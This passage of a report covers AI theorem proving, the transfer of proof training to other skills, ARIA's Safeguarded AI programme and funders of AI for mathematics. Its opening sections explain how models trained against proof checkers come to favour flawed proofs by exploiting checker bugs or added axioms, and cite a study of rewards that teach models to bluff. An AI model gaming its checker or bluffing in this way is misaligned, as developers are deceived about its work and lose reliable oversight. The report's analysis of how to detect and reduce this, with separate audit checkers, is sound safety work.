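Suppose that one in a million of a model's attempts produces a flawed proof that the checker accepts. If the model finds a correct proof once in a thousand attempts, about 0.1% of the accepted proofs are flawed. If it finds one once in ten million attempts, about 91% are flawed, even though the checker hasn't changed. At one correct proof per million attempts, half are flawed. If the statement is false, it has no correct proof, so every accepted proof is flawed.

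Making more attempts does not improve these odds. If each attempt has a one in ten million chance of being a correct proof, a program that keeps trying until the checker accepts a proof will need about 900,000 attempts on average, and the accepted proof will still be flawed 91% of the time. An accepted proof of a famous open problem therefore deserves more suspicion than an accepted proof of a textbook exercise, even when the same checker accepted both. The AI-assisted "disproof" of the Collatz conjecture, which passed two kernels in July 2026, is an example.

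The audit by Vamshi and Yang fits this pattern. DeepSeek's smaller model solved about three quarters of miniF2F with no false proofs. On PutnamBench, it correctly proved only 1% to 4% of the problems, and between 31% and 44% of its apparent solutions were false. These are shares of problems, not of attempts, and q probably differed between the two sets. The model sometimes tried the same trick on physics problems, but none of those attempts compiled.

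Training also changes q. In a simple model of training, each update multiplies the probability of every accepted attempt by the same factor, so correct and flawed proofs of one statement keep their original ratio while failures become rarer. If 91% of the accepted proofs are flawed at the start, the AI will eventually produce flawed proofs 91% of the time, rather than once in a million attempts. Training on many statements makes this worse, because a correct proof usually helps with only a few related theorems, whereas an added axiom or a checker bug may work on all of them and so be reinforced by every statement. This may explain why the acceptance rate in Meituan's run rose so abruptly.

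A related danger arises when training rewards claims that nobody checks. *Honesty Is a Race* (2026) studies a reward that a model receives for saying that a statement is derivable, whether or not that is true and without having to give a derivation. The paper measures how often the honest alternative succeeds, in order to predict when training will teach the model to bluff.

Developers can reduce the share of flawed proofs in several ways, most directly by adding a second, independent checker. If it catches 99% of the flawed proofs that pass the first, q falls to one in a hundred million, and the flawed share at p = one in ten million falls from 91% to about 9%. As with any two kernels, this holds only if nobody is searching for proofs that fool both, and a model whose reward includes both checkers would be doing so. It therefore seems wise to put strict checks in the training loop and keep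 at least one good checker out of it, for use only in audits. A growing gap between the verdicts of the training and audit checkers would be an early sign of hacking.

Breaking a problem into lemmas, originally a way to get more reward out of training, may help even more. Suppose a theorem needs ten lemmas, each of which the model proves once in ten attempts. It would prove all ten in a single attempt about once in ten billion tries, so with q at one in a million, almost everything the checker accepted would be flawed. If the model instead proves the lemmas one at a time, only about one accepted lemma in 100,000 is flawed, and the chance that any of the ten is flawed is about 0.01%. These figures assume the lemmas are true, since any accepted proof of a false lemma would be flawed.

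Neither measure removes a model's incentive to look for bugs in the software that determines its reward. On the hardest problems, a bug may be easier to find than a proof. The Lean bugs found in 2026, including the one Trail of Bits used for its very short "proof" of Fermat's Last Theorem, were all in software that a training run might have used to assign rewards. Developers who train on unsolved problems should therefore harden their checkers before the run and look closely at any sudden improvement during it.

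## Whether training on proofs improves other abilities

When training against a proof checker goes well, the model learns to write genuine proofs, and it may also learn more general skills. Critics of funding proof tools worry about this capability spillover. Specifically, they claim that a model rewarded for formal proofs also gets better at ordinary mathematics, programming, planning or AI research.

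Evidence that AI companies find formal tools useful can be mistaken for evidence of a stronger claim, that training on proofs improves a model's other abilities. In *Let's Reason Formally*, Wang, Li and colleagues (2025) combined a system that solves problems in ordinary language with one that writes formal proofs. Accuracy rose by 4.6 points on one set of competition problems and by 4.8 on another. The gain came from having the formal system available, so it is weak evidence that practice at formal proof improves a model's reasoning in general.

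An experiment could separate the two claims. Start with a model M and make two copies. Train copy F with a proof-checker reward, and copy C on something else with the same amount of computing. Then give both copies a task T that involves no formal language, with no proof assistant available:

spillover on T = (score of F on T) − (score of C on T)

usefulness of Lean on T = (score of M on T with Lean) − (score of M on T without Lean)

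Copy C matters because a developer who didn't train on proofs would use the computing power for other training. Nobody seems to have published this experiment for a large model, and the nearest studies don't test planning or AI research.

### The closest experiments

Goedel-Prover-V2, an open model that writes Lean proofs, began as Qwen3-32B, a general-purpose model with 32 billion parameters. Its developers trained it to imitate about 1.8 million examples of formal mathematics, then used reinforcement learning on Lean alone. In *Awakening the Sleeping Agent*, Chung, Lin and colleagues (2026) measured how this training affected the model's ability to use other software, such as databases and weather services. The original model scored 89.4% on one half of a standard test. The score fell to 4.6% after the imitation stage and rose to 18.1% after the reinforcement learning.

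The damage came from imitation, and the Lean rewards may have undone a little of it. This is very weak evidence for spillover because no copy of the model received other training for comparison. The test also covered only the use of software tools, so it didn't measure whether the model became better or worse at programming or ordinary mathematics.

The lost ability was easy to recover. Chung and colleagues gave the model that had been through only the imitation stage 100 examples of searching Mathlib for useful theorems while writing a proof. Its score on the general test rose to 83.8%, although none of the examples resembled the tasks in that test. The model also became too ready to use tools. When no available tool suited the request, it refrained from calling one only 21.7% of the time, against 80% for the original model. A developer can therefore specialize a model heavily and then restore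 much of its general usefulness with very few examples, so a funder can't count on a prover staying narrow.

The clearest transfer out of formal mathematics comes from *LeanPRM* (Lafuente-Mercado, Rahman and colleagues, 2026), which used Lean to grade proofs written in English. Claude models wrote the proofs one sentence at a time, with a matching Lean step for each sentence. Sentences counted as correct until a Lean step failed, and that sentence and every later one counted as incorrect. This produced 10,634 proofs with about 152,000 labelled steps, without human labelling.

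They then trained three copies of a model with 4 billion parameters. One learned to predict Lean's labels from the English alone. Another learned in the same way from an existing set of human labels. The third learned to solve mathematics problems, earning a reward for each correct final answer. On Hard2Verify, an outside test of judging difficult proofs, the untrained model scored 37.1, the copy trained on human labels 63.1 and the copy trained on Lean's labels 72.8. The copy trained on Lean's labels also scored highest on three of the other four tests. It trailed by 8.1 points on the fourth, which used short solutions much like those in the human-labelled data.

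The copy of the model trained to solve problems solved 47.5% of problems it had not trained on, up from 30.0%, but it became no better at judging proofs. Rewarding correct answers did not improve even this closely related skill, at least in a model this small.

This is good evidence that a proof checker can improve reasoning in ordinary language, though the method differs somewhat from the one critics have in mind. The model was rewarded for matching Lean's verdict on someone else's proof and never wrote a formal proof itself. Lafuente-Mercado and colleagues also did not try the same proofs with labels from an AI judge, so part of the gain may come from studying proofs instead of short solutions. The practical benefit was modest: when choosing among 16 attempts at an olympiad problem, the model picked a correct proof 35.9% of the time, against 32.4% for a random choice.

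One sponsor of the work was the Alignment Project, which the UK AI Security Institute funds. This kind of spillover may also help with safety, because a model that can find the faulty step in an English argument could help people supervise other AI systems.

The study also suggests why training on formal proofs might teach a model a lot about Lean and less about mathematics. An AI judge read 47 proofs that the labelling process had marked incorrect and found no mistake in 20 of them. Most of the disputed steps seem to have failed because of how the model used Lean, such as when it rewrote an equation in the wrong direction. A model trained directly on whether Lean accepts its proofs would get no reward for those sound arguments, so it would have to learn how Lean works and what its library contains to be rewarded for mathematics it could already do.

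*Where and What to Reward* (2026) compares several kinds of reward, none of which uses Lean. A model trained on mathematics problems with checkable answers gained 24.4 points on HumanEval, a programming test, although its training included almost no programming. A copy trained on conversations, with a learned reward model as the grader, gained 23.8 points, and a copy trained on checkable questions from the web gained 25.7, so checkable mathematics had no special advantage for improving programming. The kind of reward mattered much more on open-ended tasks, where runs with nearly the same mathematics and programming scores ranged from 64.2 to 79.4 on one test.

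| Model and training | Test | Before | After |
|---|---|---|---|
| Qwen3-32B, imitation of formal mathematics | Using other software | 89.4 | 4.6 |
| The resulting prover, reinforcement learning on Lean | Using other software | 4.6 | 18.1 |
| Qwen3-4B, Lean's labels | Judging English proofs | 37.1 | 72.8 |
| Qwen3-4B, human labels | Judging English proofs | 37.1 | 63.1 |
| Qwen3-4B, correct final answers | Judging English proofs | 37.1 | 33.6 |
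| Base model, checkable mathematics answers | Programming | 58.5 | 82.9 |
| Base model, learned reward for conversation | Programming | 58.5 | 82.3 |

Only the second row involves a model rewarded for its own formal proofs, and that row has no comparison group. The last two rows show why one is needed, because training on conversations did almost as well as training on mathematics. Someone who saw only the mathematics result would credit mathematics with the whole gain.

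Better tests for the missing experiment already exist. *MathAdv* (2026) contains 321 problems, mostly from university textbooks, and pairs suitable ones with related tasks in ordinary language. In these tasks, the model must give the answer directly, identify the relevant theorem or strategy, or work on a disguised version of the problem with the same underlying idea. A developer could run these tests before and after proof-checker training to see whether the model had improved at mathematics or only at using Lean.

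### Ordinary language and Lean in the best results

If rewards from a proof checker were by far the best way to build mathematical ability, systems trained with them should lead the field. They did for a while, as AlphaProof's near-gold result at the 2024 International Mathematical Olympiad showed.

In July 2025 an experimental OpenAI model and Google DeepMind's Gemini Deep Think each solved five of the six olympiad problems in ordinary language, within the contestants' time limit. Harmonic's Aristotle and ByteDance's Seed-Prover also solved five, with proofs in Lean, but Seed-Prover finished its fifth after the contest. Aristotle also used ordinary-language reasoning to propose lemmas for its formal search. Deep Think, which wrote no Lean in the contest, did better than Google's AlphaProof had a year earlier.

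The 2025 results show that a system can reach gold-medal standard without writing formal proofs in the contest, although formal proofs may have played a part in its training. Google reported that its model's training drew on theorem-proving data but didn't say whether any of that data was formal.

The research results of 2026 mostly have the same order, with an argument in ordinary mathematics first and the Lean version later.

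| Result | What came first |
|---|---|
| Fermat's Last Theorem | Wiles's proof, about three decades before Claude's Lean version |
| Classification of finite simple groups | The published human proof |
| OpenAI's Navier–Stokes solution | The solution, with the Lean version afterwards |
| GPT-5.6 Sol's results on attention | The proofs in ordinary language |
| Aristotle's proof of Erdős problem 124 | The Lean proof |
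| Riemann hypothesis | Unclear |

虎嗅网's *OpenAI首席科学家称深度学习研究或于2027年前后出现「雪崩式」加速* (2026) reports that a mathematician at Anthropic, working with Claude, released about 17 million lines of Lean on the Riemann hypothesis. The report leaves open whether they had a complete argument in ordinary mathematics first. OpenAI's collection of 722 papers fits the general pattern better, since more than half were released without Lean code.

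This order is evidence about how the models search for proofs, but much weaker evidence about how they acquired the ability. A model could earn millions of rewards from Lean during training and then reason in English when working on an open problem. Only the developers know what mixture of rewards produced their strongest models.

### General models that became provers

Transfer in the other direction, from general ability to proving, is easier to see. *Numina-Lean-Agent* (2026) describes a prover built on Claude Code, Anthropic's general coding agent, without training a special model. The agent was given tools for searching Mathlib and working with Lean, and a way to ask other language models for help when stuck. The Claude models behind the zlib and Fermat proofs were also general-purpose.

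Access to Lean explains some of this success. *IndiMathBench* (2025) reports how often general models could translate 312 problems into statements that Lean would accept. Claude Opus 4 managed 4.1% without help and 77.9% when it could read documentation and Lean's error messages. GPT-5 went from 30.5% to 75.3%. Both models improved without retraining. Lean can accept an unfaithful translation, but the size of the gains suggests that outdated knowledge of Lean's syntax held the models back more than any inability to express mathematics precisely.

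Smaller general models still need specialized training. Qwen3-32B solved 14.3% of miniF2F problems within 32 attempts, while a prover trained from it by imitation solved 84.0%. On ProofNet, a set of university-level problems, the gap was narrower, at 13.4% against 21.5%. When the original model wrote the final proof after searching Mathlib, fewer than one in 200 of its proofs compiled. Training a dedicated prover therefore seems most useful for models some way behind the frontier.

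Frontier models described as "without special training" may still have trained on Lean, because Mathlib is public and companies have every reason to include Lean in the text they train on and the tasks they reward. Some of the models' skill may therefore come from the same proof-checker rewards whose effects are in dispute. Still, the simplest explanation for their rapid progress in Lean is that they became much better at reasoning and programming in general, and Lean proofs require both.

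### Whether mathematics feeds AI development

The most worrying form of spillover would be a loop in which mathematical AI helps to build stronger AI. *Perplexity and Intelligence* (Pachocki, 2026), published on 22 November by OpenAI's chief scientist, reports measurements relevant to this. Pachocki argues that most AI methods harness an intelligence that comes from a much simpler process, training a model to predict a very large body of text. Developers call this stage pretraining, and they call the model it produces, before any reinforcement learning, the base model.

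Raschka (2026), in *Pre-training is (still) not plateauing*, explains the measure. For each of N tokens in a text the model has not seen, take the probability pᵢ that the model gave to the token that actually came next. The log-perplexity is then

L = −(ln p₁ + ln p₂ + … + ln p_N) / N

and a lower value means better prediction. A score of 0.99 corresponds to a typical probability of about 37% for the right token, since e^(−0.99) ≈ 0.37, and a score of 0.76 to about 47%. OpenAI measured its models on a sample of its own code.

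GPT-3.5 scored about 0.99, where lower is better, and Stanciuc (2026), in *OpenAI's chief scientist calls for industry-wide limits on AI models*, puts the newest models below 0.8. According to 虎嗅网, new results on open mathematical problems began appearing steadily at about 0.76, and Pachocki thinks another jump in ability may come between 0.68 and 0.70. Cotra, Denain and Cunningham (2026), in *Interpreting a recent acceleration in pretraining loss*, calculate that the score fell by about 0.022 a year from 2022 to early 2026 and has fallen by about 0.156 a year since.

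These figures suggest that mathematical ability follows from general ability. They do not directly support the idea that proof training produces general ability, because they measure base models, which have not yet gone through reinforcement learning. Rewarding a model for proofs at that stage could affect only the scores of later models, either because the trained model helps researchers improve pretraining or because its proofs go into the next model's training text.

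OpenAI reports something like the first of these. According to 虎嗅网's summary, the company's coding agent Codex contributed to insights about pretraining. Between March and October 2026, the share of tasks lasting two to four hours that agents completed on their own rose from 23% to 46%. This is evidence that AI speeds up AI research, and Pachocki thinks deep learning research could see an avalanche of progress around 2027. But Codex is an agent that writes code, and the account does not link its skill to formal proof.

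The same data support a better argument for spillover from checkable rewards in general. Mowshowitz (2026), in *OpenAI Shares Perplexity As Measure of Intelligence*, points out that GPT-5.2 scored little better than GPT-4 had almost three years earlier. OpenAI's models improved enormously in that time, so most of the gain must have come from training after the base model was finished and the shift to models that reason at length. Raschka recalls that the field focused mostly on reinforcement learning with checkable rewards in 2025 and 2026. Broad gains from such rewards are therefore very plausible, though the rewards include answer keys and software tests as well as proof checkers, and OpenAI has not published the proportions.

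The measurements have weaknesses too. OpenAI changed how it divides text into tokens after GPT-4, which may make older and newer scores hard to compare. It also admits that the sample of code is small. The philosopher Toby Ord suspects that the shape of the curve is an artefact of the measurement, but Mowshowitz doubts this.

There are few documented cases of AI-found mathematics being used to build AI. The best known is AlphaEvolve, a Google DeepMind system announced in May 2025, in which language models propose changes to a program and an automatic test selects the best versions. It found a better way to divide up large matrix multiplications in the software that trains Gemini, which made that part of the software 23% faster and cut Gemini's training time by about 1%. It also proposed a simpler arithmetic circuit for one of Google's AI chips. A 1% saving is worth a lot of money at Google's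 scale, but it hardly changes the pace of AI progress.

Google obtained the training gain from AlphaEvolve without a proof assistant, because the system's automatic test measured speed. AlphaEvolve also found a way to multiply certain 4 × 4 matrices with 48 multiplications instead of 49. This is a more striking mathematical result, but Google did not report using it in training. GPT-5.6 Sol's theorems about what attention can compute also concern AI directly, but they describe existing designs and have no known effect on new ones.

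Developers who want a model that is good at AI research can also train that ability more directly than through theorem proving. They can ask the model to improve a small training run and reward it according to how far the loss falls. Checking this result is slower and noisier than checking a proof, but the reward is for the ability they want, so they depend less on practice in Lean carrying over.

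## ARIA's Safeguarded AI programme

ARIA's £59 million Safeguarded AI programme began in 2024 and ends in late 2027. In 2025, ARIA cancelled an £18 million award for machine learning and moved the money into tools, because it decided that AI companies would soon develop the same abilities anyway. Anyone considering paying to train AI on proofs has to ask whether that is true. The programme's plan for reducing the danger from AI has also changed a good deal since it began.

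### The 2024 plan

David Dalrymple, a software engineer usually known as davidad, designed the programme and was its first director. Dalrymple (2024), in *Safeguarded AI*, starts from the weakness of the usual ways of testing a model. An evaluation puts a finite set of questions to the model, so it can reveal a danger but gives little confidence that there is none. Experts who try to provoke bad behaviour cannot try everything either. Dalrymple wanted a guarantee that covers an infinite set I of conditions a system might meet once people use it:

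for every condition C in I, the probability that the system does something unsafe under C is at most p

The design has the three parts of guaranteed safe AI: a world model, a specification and a verifier. Dalrymple planned to build all three with the help of frontier AI models, and called the result a gatekeeper. In outline, it works like this:

1. Developers take copies of a frontier model and adapt each copy to a different job.
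2. Some copies help scientists turn papers and measurements into a mathematical model of the place where the system will work, such as a power grid. Others help the people affected to agree on numerical limits for risk.
3. People review every change to the model and the limits, much as programmers review changes to shared code.
4. Another copy becomes the controller that will do the work. A training loop adjusts it until it performs well and is easy to verify.
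5. A further copy searches for a proof certificate, which is evidence that the controller stays within the limits. If the search turns up a situation where the controller fails, that situation becomes a new training example.
6. A small, formally verified checker accepts or rejects the certificate, and the operator deploys the controller only if the checker accepts.

The models that help people in step 2 would have roughly human ability. The controller and the AI that searches for proofs could be far more capable, because the checker would not depend on their honesty.

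A certificate can be much shorter than the facts it establishes. Suppose a warehouse's stock of a medicine rises by one crate on any given day with probability q, falls by one otherwise, and q is always at least 2/3. The specification requires the chance of ever running out to be below 1 in 10,000. The certificate is the function V(n) = (1/2)ⁿ, where n is the number of crates. It equals 1 when the stock is empty, and on average it never rises from one day to the next:

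q × V(n + 1) + (1 − q) × V(n − 1) = (2 − 3q/2) × V(n) ≤ V(n) if q ≥ 2/3

A standard theorem about random processes then shows that the chance of ever running out, starting from n crates, is at most V(n). With 14 crates, that bound is 1 in 16,384, so the warehouse meets its limit. The checker needs only a line of algebra, and the result covers every permitted q and an unlimited number of days, which no simulation could do. Finding such a function for a real supply chain is the hard part, and Dalrymple wanted AI to do it.

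The guarantee depends on the model. If q were really 0.6, the chance of running out would be about 0.34%, or 34 times the limit, even though the proof would still be valid. Critics of guaranteed safe AI had this kind of failure in mind.

Dalrymple split the work into tools, machine learning and applications, each meant to refute a common objection. The tools would show that people can formally define safety in the real world. Machine learning would show that a controller with a guarantee can outperform one without. Applications would show that organisations would use such systems, first in areas such as electricity grids, supply chains or clinical trials.

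Dalrymple wanted the tools to be open source, so that countries or companies that distrust each other could check certificates from each other's AI systems. The machine-learning work would instead take place in a secure facility, where researchers would work under strict non-disclosure agreements and keep most inventions as trade secrets. Dalrymple wanted this secrecy because success "would substantially facilitate AI misuse" as well as prevent accidents. A method for making AI reliably meet any specification would also work for a harmful one.

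Dalrymple's most ambitious hope was an international agreement to use very powerful AI only inside such safeguards. In a simple game-theoretic model, nobody gains by breaking the agreement if the safeguarded route can protect humanity from rogue AI within 15 years and yields more than 5% of the value of unrestricted AI in the meantime. Dalrymple called the model's assumptions plausible, but under the model the whole strategy depended on how much time there was.

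### The cancelled award

ARIA funded theory first, offering up to £3.5 million for the first year and expecting to make 10 to 16 awards (Innovate UK Business Connect, *Safeguarded AI*, 2024). By August 2026, ARIA's *Safeguarded AI* listed 22 funded theory projects, seven of which had closed, including Vanessa Kosoy's on the mathematics of learning. A second call offered £14.2 million to between three and six teams for infrastructure and user interfaces, with a decision after 12 months on whether to continue (Innovate UK Business Connect, *ARIA*).

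University of Oxford's *Oxford researchers awarded ARIA funding to develop safety-first AI* (2025) reports that nine teams received funding for work on applications. One of them, led by the start-up HASH, interviewed more than 80 people working in pharmaceutical supply chains, built mathematical models of the processes they described, and looked for where a safeguarded AI would be most useful.

ARIA wanted a single non-profit organisation with strong governance and security to do the machine learning work. It funded up to five teams to spend three and a half months writing full proposals for the £18 million, according to its *Safeguarded AI* funding page. Shortly before the deadline, Dalrymple told colleagues that ARIA would probably choose none of the teams. In ARIA's interview *AI progress and a Safeguarded AI pivot* (2025), he recalls the chief technology officer asking, "What if we just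 stop it right now?" The chief executive agreed, and ARIA called off the competition.

Dalrymple's reason for the cancellation was that the last four or five frontier models had all been more capable than he expected. He thought most of what the award was meant to produce would soon arrive "by default". In 2026, this has happened for proof search. AI models developed without any support from the award produced Anthropic's library proofs and Google DeepMind's Signal proofs.

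The award was also meant to fund step 4, training controllers that are easy to verify, and the case for cancelling that part is weaker. AI companies have much more interest in models that write correct code than in a neural network that can run a power grid within proven limits. None of the big proofs of 2026 involved training a network to be verifiable. HASH's *Safeguarded AI* explains that ARIA no longer regards fine-tuned models as a prerequisite for using the mathematical tools. That seems right, but it doesn't settle who will train the controllers.

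When ARIA dropped the award, it also dropped the plan for secrecy. Commercial models that anyone can pay to use now have the abilities Dalrymple wanted to keep in a guarded laboratory, and ARIA will release its own tools openly, including to AI companies that want to train on them.

ARIA then cancelled the second phase of the applications work, which would have put safeguarded controllers into real physical systems. ARIA explains on its *Safeguarded AI* programme page that the gatekeeper was meant to be a much safer way to release AI than a general-purpose chat service. That plan assumed that developers might hold back AI with dangerous uses, and ARIA now considers the assumption false because such AI is openly available. The nine projects continued to their scheduled ends, with extensions possible for a few. Dalrymple became a technical adviser. Nora Ammann, who had helped run the programme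 from the start and has defended guaranteed safe AI against its critics, took over as director.

### The 2026 thesis

The programme's second thesis came out in May 2026. In *Safeguarded AI*, Ammann gives two reasons for a new plan. AI had advanced faster than anyone running the programme expected, and a timely international consensus on gatekeepers had become less likely. Ammann does not argue the second point at length, but it follows from Dalrymple's model, because an agreement that needs up to 15 years of patience is hard to reach when powerful systems are already on sale. The programme now aims to make society more resilient by helping people build software and infrastructure that stay secure when others misuse AI.

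The tools have four strands, all fully funded by May 2026.

Under **Theory**, ARIA funds researchers who are looking for a common mathematical language for writing and combining different kinds of models. Engineers describe power grids with differential equations, computer networks with diagrams, and random events with probabilities, and these descriptions do not easily combine. The researchers mostly use category theory, the branch of mathematics that studies how structures fit together. The language also has to express both risks with known odds and possibilities to which nobody can assign odds. In the warehouse example, the daily chance of gaining a crate is the first kind of uncertainty, and the unknown value of q above 2/3 is the second.

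Ammann compares the most ambitious version with the relational model that Edgar Codd proposed in 1970, which most of the world's databases now use. The first commercial database to use SQL appeared nine years later, in 1979, so ARIA may not know by 2027 whether its theory has succeeded.

The **infrastructure** work covers storing and checking formal work when thousands of AI agents produce it. Ammann wants a kind of database that accepts a new theorem only with a proof and can add a fact without rechecking everything. Each agent would work on its own copy, and the database would merge the results. When two changes conflict, it would report which constraint they break rather than which lines of text differ.

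The Fermat project shows why this could help, since its agents' shared platform checked each theorem separately and Anthropic had to rebuild the whole proof afterwards. Ammann's other complaint, that checking must wait for a serial kernel, is less convincing because running the tactics takes far longer than checking the finished proofs. Storing those proofs in machine-readable form should therefore save much more time than a faster kernel. A new checker would also lack the hostile scrutiny that Lean's kernel received in 2026.

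**Interaction** covers the specifications and assumptions, which people still have to read. The teams are designing ways for people to write these with AI, see edge cases and hidden assumptions, and follow a project that moves much faster than they do. The teams also want monitors that compare incoming data with the world model. If stock in the warehouse was rising on only 60% of days, a monitor would warn that the guarantee no longer applied.

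**Sociotechnical integration** is about who chooses the limits and who accepts the proofs. Somebody has to decide whether a 1 in 10,000 risk of running out of a medicine is acceptable, and patients and warehouse owners may disagree. Ammann wants methods for combining such preferences. She also wants people who did not produce a proof to be able to use it. A regulator needs to know that the proof concerns the software the company runs, and the company may want to show this without revealing the code. Cryptographic methods exist for some of this, but nobody has yet adapted them to proofs of this size.

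ARIA also opened the applications area to pure software. Ammann describes progress as modelling more complex systems, from simple programs to machines in an unpredictable environment, and bringing verified results closer to everyday use. Cybersecurity comes first because the need is urgent and the methods are most ready. ARIA's chief executive is now Kathleen Fisher, who started HACMS, a DARPA programme that tested verified vehicle software against hackers.

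### The cybersecurity call

In November 2025, Dalrymple's favourite candidate for a demonstration was a verified firewall. It would protect connections within power grids, water systems and air traffic control that used to run over private wires and now cross the internet. Six months later, ARIA offered £20 million for a wider set of targets in its *Safeguarded AI* (2026) call for proposals.

| | Blue teams | Red team |
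|---|---|---|
| Number planned | 3 to 6 | 1 |
| Money | About £2.5m to £3.5m each | About £2m to £3m |
| Job | Build security software and prove its main properties | Attack every blue team's system in every cycle |
| Contract | Research funding | Commercial service |
| End | November 2027 | November 2027 |

Work runs in eight-week cycles. A blue team spends six weeks building and verifying a component, a red team attacks it for a week, and in the last week the blue team studies the red team's report and agrees a new target with ARIA. The same organisation cannot be both blue team and red team. ARIA chose short cycles because it expects the size of system that AI can verify to keep growing, so a target that is ambitious in September may be easy by the following spring.

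A typical blue team has two to four people and may spend up to £200,000 per cycle on computing. Over seven cycles, the maximum is £1.4 million, about half of a typical award.

The call names four kinds of target:

- components that protect critical infrastructure and that operators can add without replacing old equipment
- widely used software such as operating systems, browsers and compilers
- the systems that run AI models, where a flaw could expose customers' data or a model's weights
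- proof checkers themselves, because AI systems searching for proofs will also find the checkers' bugs

One of ARIA's examples is a control system that decides which devices may reach which others on private networks using WireGuard, the encrypted connection software that Galois is also working on. The team would have to prove that each device can discover or reach only the machines the rules allow, and that this stays true when someone adds a device, changes a key or withdraws access. The proof would take the encrypted connection itself as given. Another example is SSH, the standard way to log in to a remote server. A team could start with the code that reads incoming data and handles logins, and aim eventually for a complete replacement server.

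ARIA requires teams to publish every specification and proof so that outsiders can inspect the basis for any security claim. Teams own the software, but if they have done nothing to get it used within 12 months of finishing, ARIA can reassign the commercial rights or require them to release the code. This rule is sensible, given how slowly open-source maintainers have adopted fixes for known bugs.

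The economic argument in the call is less careful. ARIA puts the worldwide cost of cyberattacks at several trillion pounds a year, estimates that 30% to 40% comes from attacks that work purely by sending data to faulty software, and concludes that a robust defence would be worth at least a trillion pounds a year. Saving that much would require proofs about nearly all important software, and nearly everyone would have to install that software. The same estimate implies that the other 60% to 70% comes from phishing, compromised suppliers and similar routes that these proofs do not cover.

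The red team is the best feature of the call. When Anthropic and DeepMind proved their theorems in 2026, neither reported an independent attack on the finished software like the one HACMS arranged. A red team tests what a proof leaves out, such as a missing requirement or a wrong assumption about how people will use the program. But one week is short, especially since the red team has to attack several systems at once. The HACMS hackers had six weeks for one helicopter. Using AI for the attacks and being able to watch the blue teams build their systems should make up for some of the difference.

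ARIA has since chosen eight projects and committed £22 million to them, which is more money and more teams than it had planned. According to its programme page, they range from containing AI agents to protecting code on millions of Android devices, and include both hardware and software. The programme also funds Keystone, the project on verified AI inference. More blue teams can still apply to join. Innovate UK Business Connect's *ARIA* gave 31 October 2026 as the next cut-off, and ARIA reviews applications in quarterly batches without promising an award in each.

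Projects that started on 1 September, the start date planned in the call, would have finished their first cycle in late October. In December, ARIA's programme page did not yet include any red-team results, so this part of the programme can so far be judged only on its design.

### Progress by its own standards

| Aim in 2024 | Position in December 2026 |
|---|---|
| A shared language and platform for world models, specifications and certificates | In progress and fully funded |
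| Frontier AI that helps experts build models, and controllers that provably meet their limits | Award cancelled |
| A safeguarded AI that creates value in a critical physical system | Preparatory projects only, second phase cancelled |
| International consensus on using powerful AI only with guarantees | Put aside as unlikely in time |

Dalrymple wrote that success in any one of the three technical areas would make the programme worthwhile, and by that standard it can still succeed. But its funding will probably run out before anyone tests the idea that made it unusual. That test would put a neural controller with a proof certificate in charge of part of a grid or supply chain and compare it with what operators do today. Without it, the programme will not show whether the gatekeeper works.

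The new aim is easier to reach and judge, but less distinctive. ARIA's rule is to fund work that is unlikely to happen without it. Its call in May cited a 2025 benchmark in which AI failed most of the Lean tasks. By November, Google DeepMind had proved security properties of Signal's compiled code. A blue team with four people and £3 million will struggle to impress with a large proof alone. It can still do things AI companies have less reason to do, such as getting a verified component into a water company's network, facing a hostile red team every eight weeks, or proving a proof checker correct.

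Ammann lists several questions that the programme has not settled, including how far the approach depends on AI models behaving well. AI also helps to write the specifications, where a proof checker offers no protection. Ammann plans to keep watching whether it is reasonable to assume that frontier models will stay steerable until 2030. This dependence is a gap in a programme whose appeal is that nobody has to trust the AI, and the interaction strand is the part most likely to narrow it.

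Another open question is how quickly formal methods will spread from cybersecurity to engineering and planning, and whether that would justify a new applications call in 2027. A call published that spring would give teams only a few months to work before the programme closes. Extending the end date would make more sense, especially for the grid and supply-chain work that ARIA dropped.

It is also unclear who is in charge of these decisions. ARIA named Ammann as director on its programme page when it explained the handover, but in December 2026 the page's team list had no programme director. It listed Agustín Martínez Suñé as science and technology lead and Dalrymple as adviser. The page gives no reason for this, and it may be only an omission.

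Ammann expects the most important uses of the tools to come from other people after the programme ends, so someone will have to maintain the software, write the documentation and decide on changes. An abandoned proof checker is more dangerous than an abandoned modelling language, because people may keep trusting the checker's results after someone finds a bug in it. Lean's developers fixed one such bug within an hour in July 2026 because they had paid staff. ARIA would need to arrange similar support for its own checker before November 2027, at a small cost compared with the £18 million it has already moved into tools.

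## Who pays for AI in mathematics, and for what

ARIA pays for formal tools to make AI safer, but the other large donors in this field mainly want to advance mathematics. The largest are the trading firm XTX Markets and its founder, Alex Gerko, who together have committed $41.5 million since December 2024 to AI for mathematics, Lean and Mathlib. Investors have put several times as much into companies that write formal proofs, so donors matter most for the work that companies have little reason to pay for.

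### The AI for Math Fund and Gerko's gift

Renaissance Philanthropy, a nonprofit that designs and runs funds for donors, manages the AI for Math Fund with XTX's money. The fund invited applications on 5 December 2024, when it had $9.2 million (Constantin, 2024, *AI for Math Fund announcement*). It offered grants of up to $1 million, for up to two years, in four categories: finished software tools, datasets, teaching and community building, and risky research ideas. According to UCLA, 280 teams applied, and XTX doubled its funding to $18 million because so many proposals were good. In September 2025 the fund announced 29 winners, about one applicant in ten. The average grant was about $620,000.

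In March 2026 Renaissance Philanthropy (2026) announced another $13.5 million, which brought the total to $31.5 million. Of the new money, $10.5 million was for a second round of grants and $3 million for small grants and community building. Under the terms in Renaissance Philanthropy's *AI for Math Fund*, recipients must make all their code, data and results public. Small grants go up to $100,000 and can pay for prototypes, benchmarks or workshops. The fund also offered students $20,000 to $30,000 to spend ten weeks of the summer with one of the 2025 winners. It planned to choose the second round's winners in August.

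Gerko gave a further $10 million in July 2025, half to Lean FRO and half to Mathlib. Renaissance Philanthropy's *Lean FRO and Mathlib receive $10M from XTX Markets Founder Alex Gerko* explains that Lean FRO would use its half to make Lean easier to use, mainly by connecting formal proofs with ordinary mathematical language. Mathlib's half would expand the library, including definitions useful for programming, and start the Mathlib Initiative, which hires professional reviewers. Neither half was meant to make Lean's kernel less likely to accept invalid proofs, though the bugs of summer 2026 showed that this work needed money too.

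### What the first grants build

The table sorts eleven of the first 29 projects by what they build.

| Purpose | Projects |
|---|---|
| Libraries | A link between Mathlib and a large database of number theory |
| Proof tools | AI assistants for Isabelle; automatic proof search for Lean; a link between Lean and Macaulay2, a program for algebraic calculations |
| Translation into Lean | Software that translates whole papers; additions to language models that make them write valid Lean |
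| Datasets | Statements of recent research theorems; proofs that record where each idea came from |
| Verified code | A dataset and model for proving things about programs that run continuously |
| Teaching | A tutor for undergraduates; guides to parts of Mathlib |

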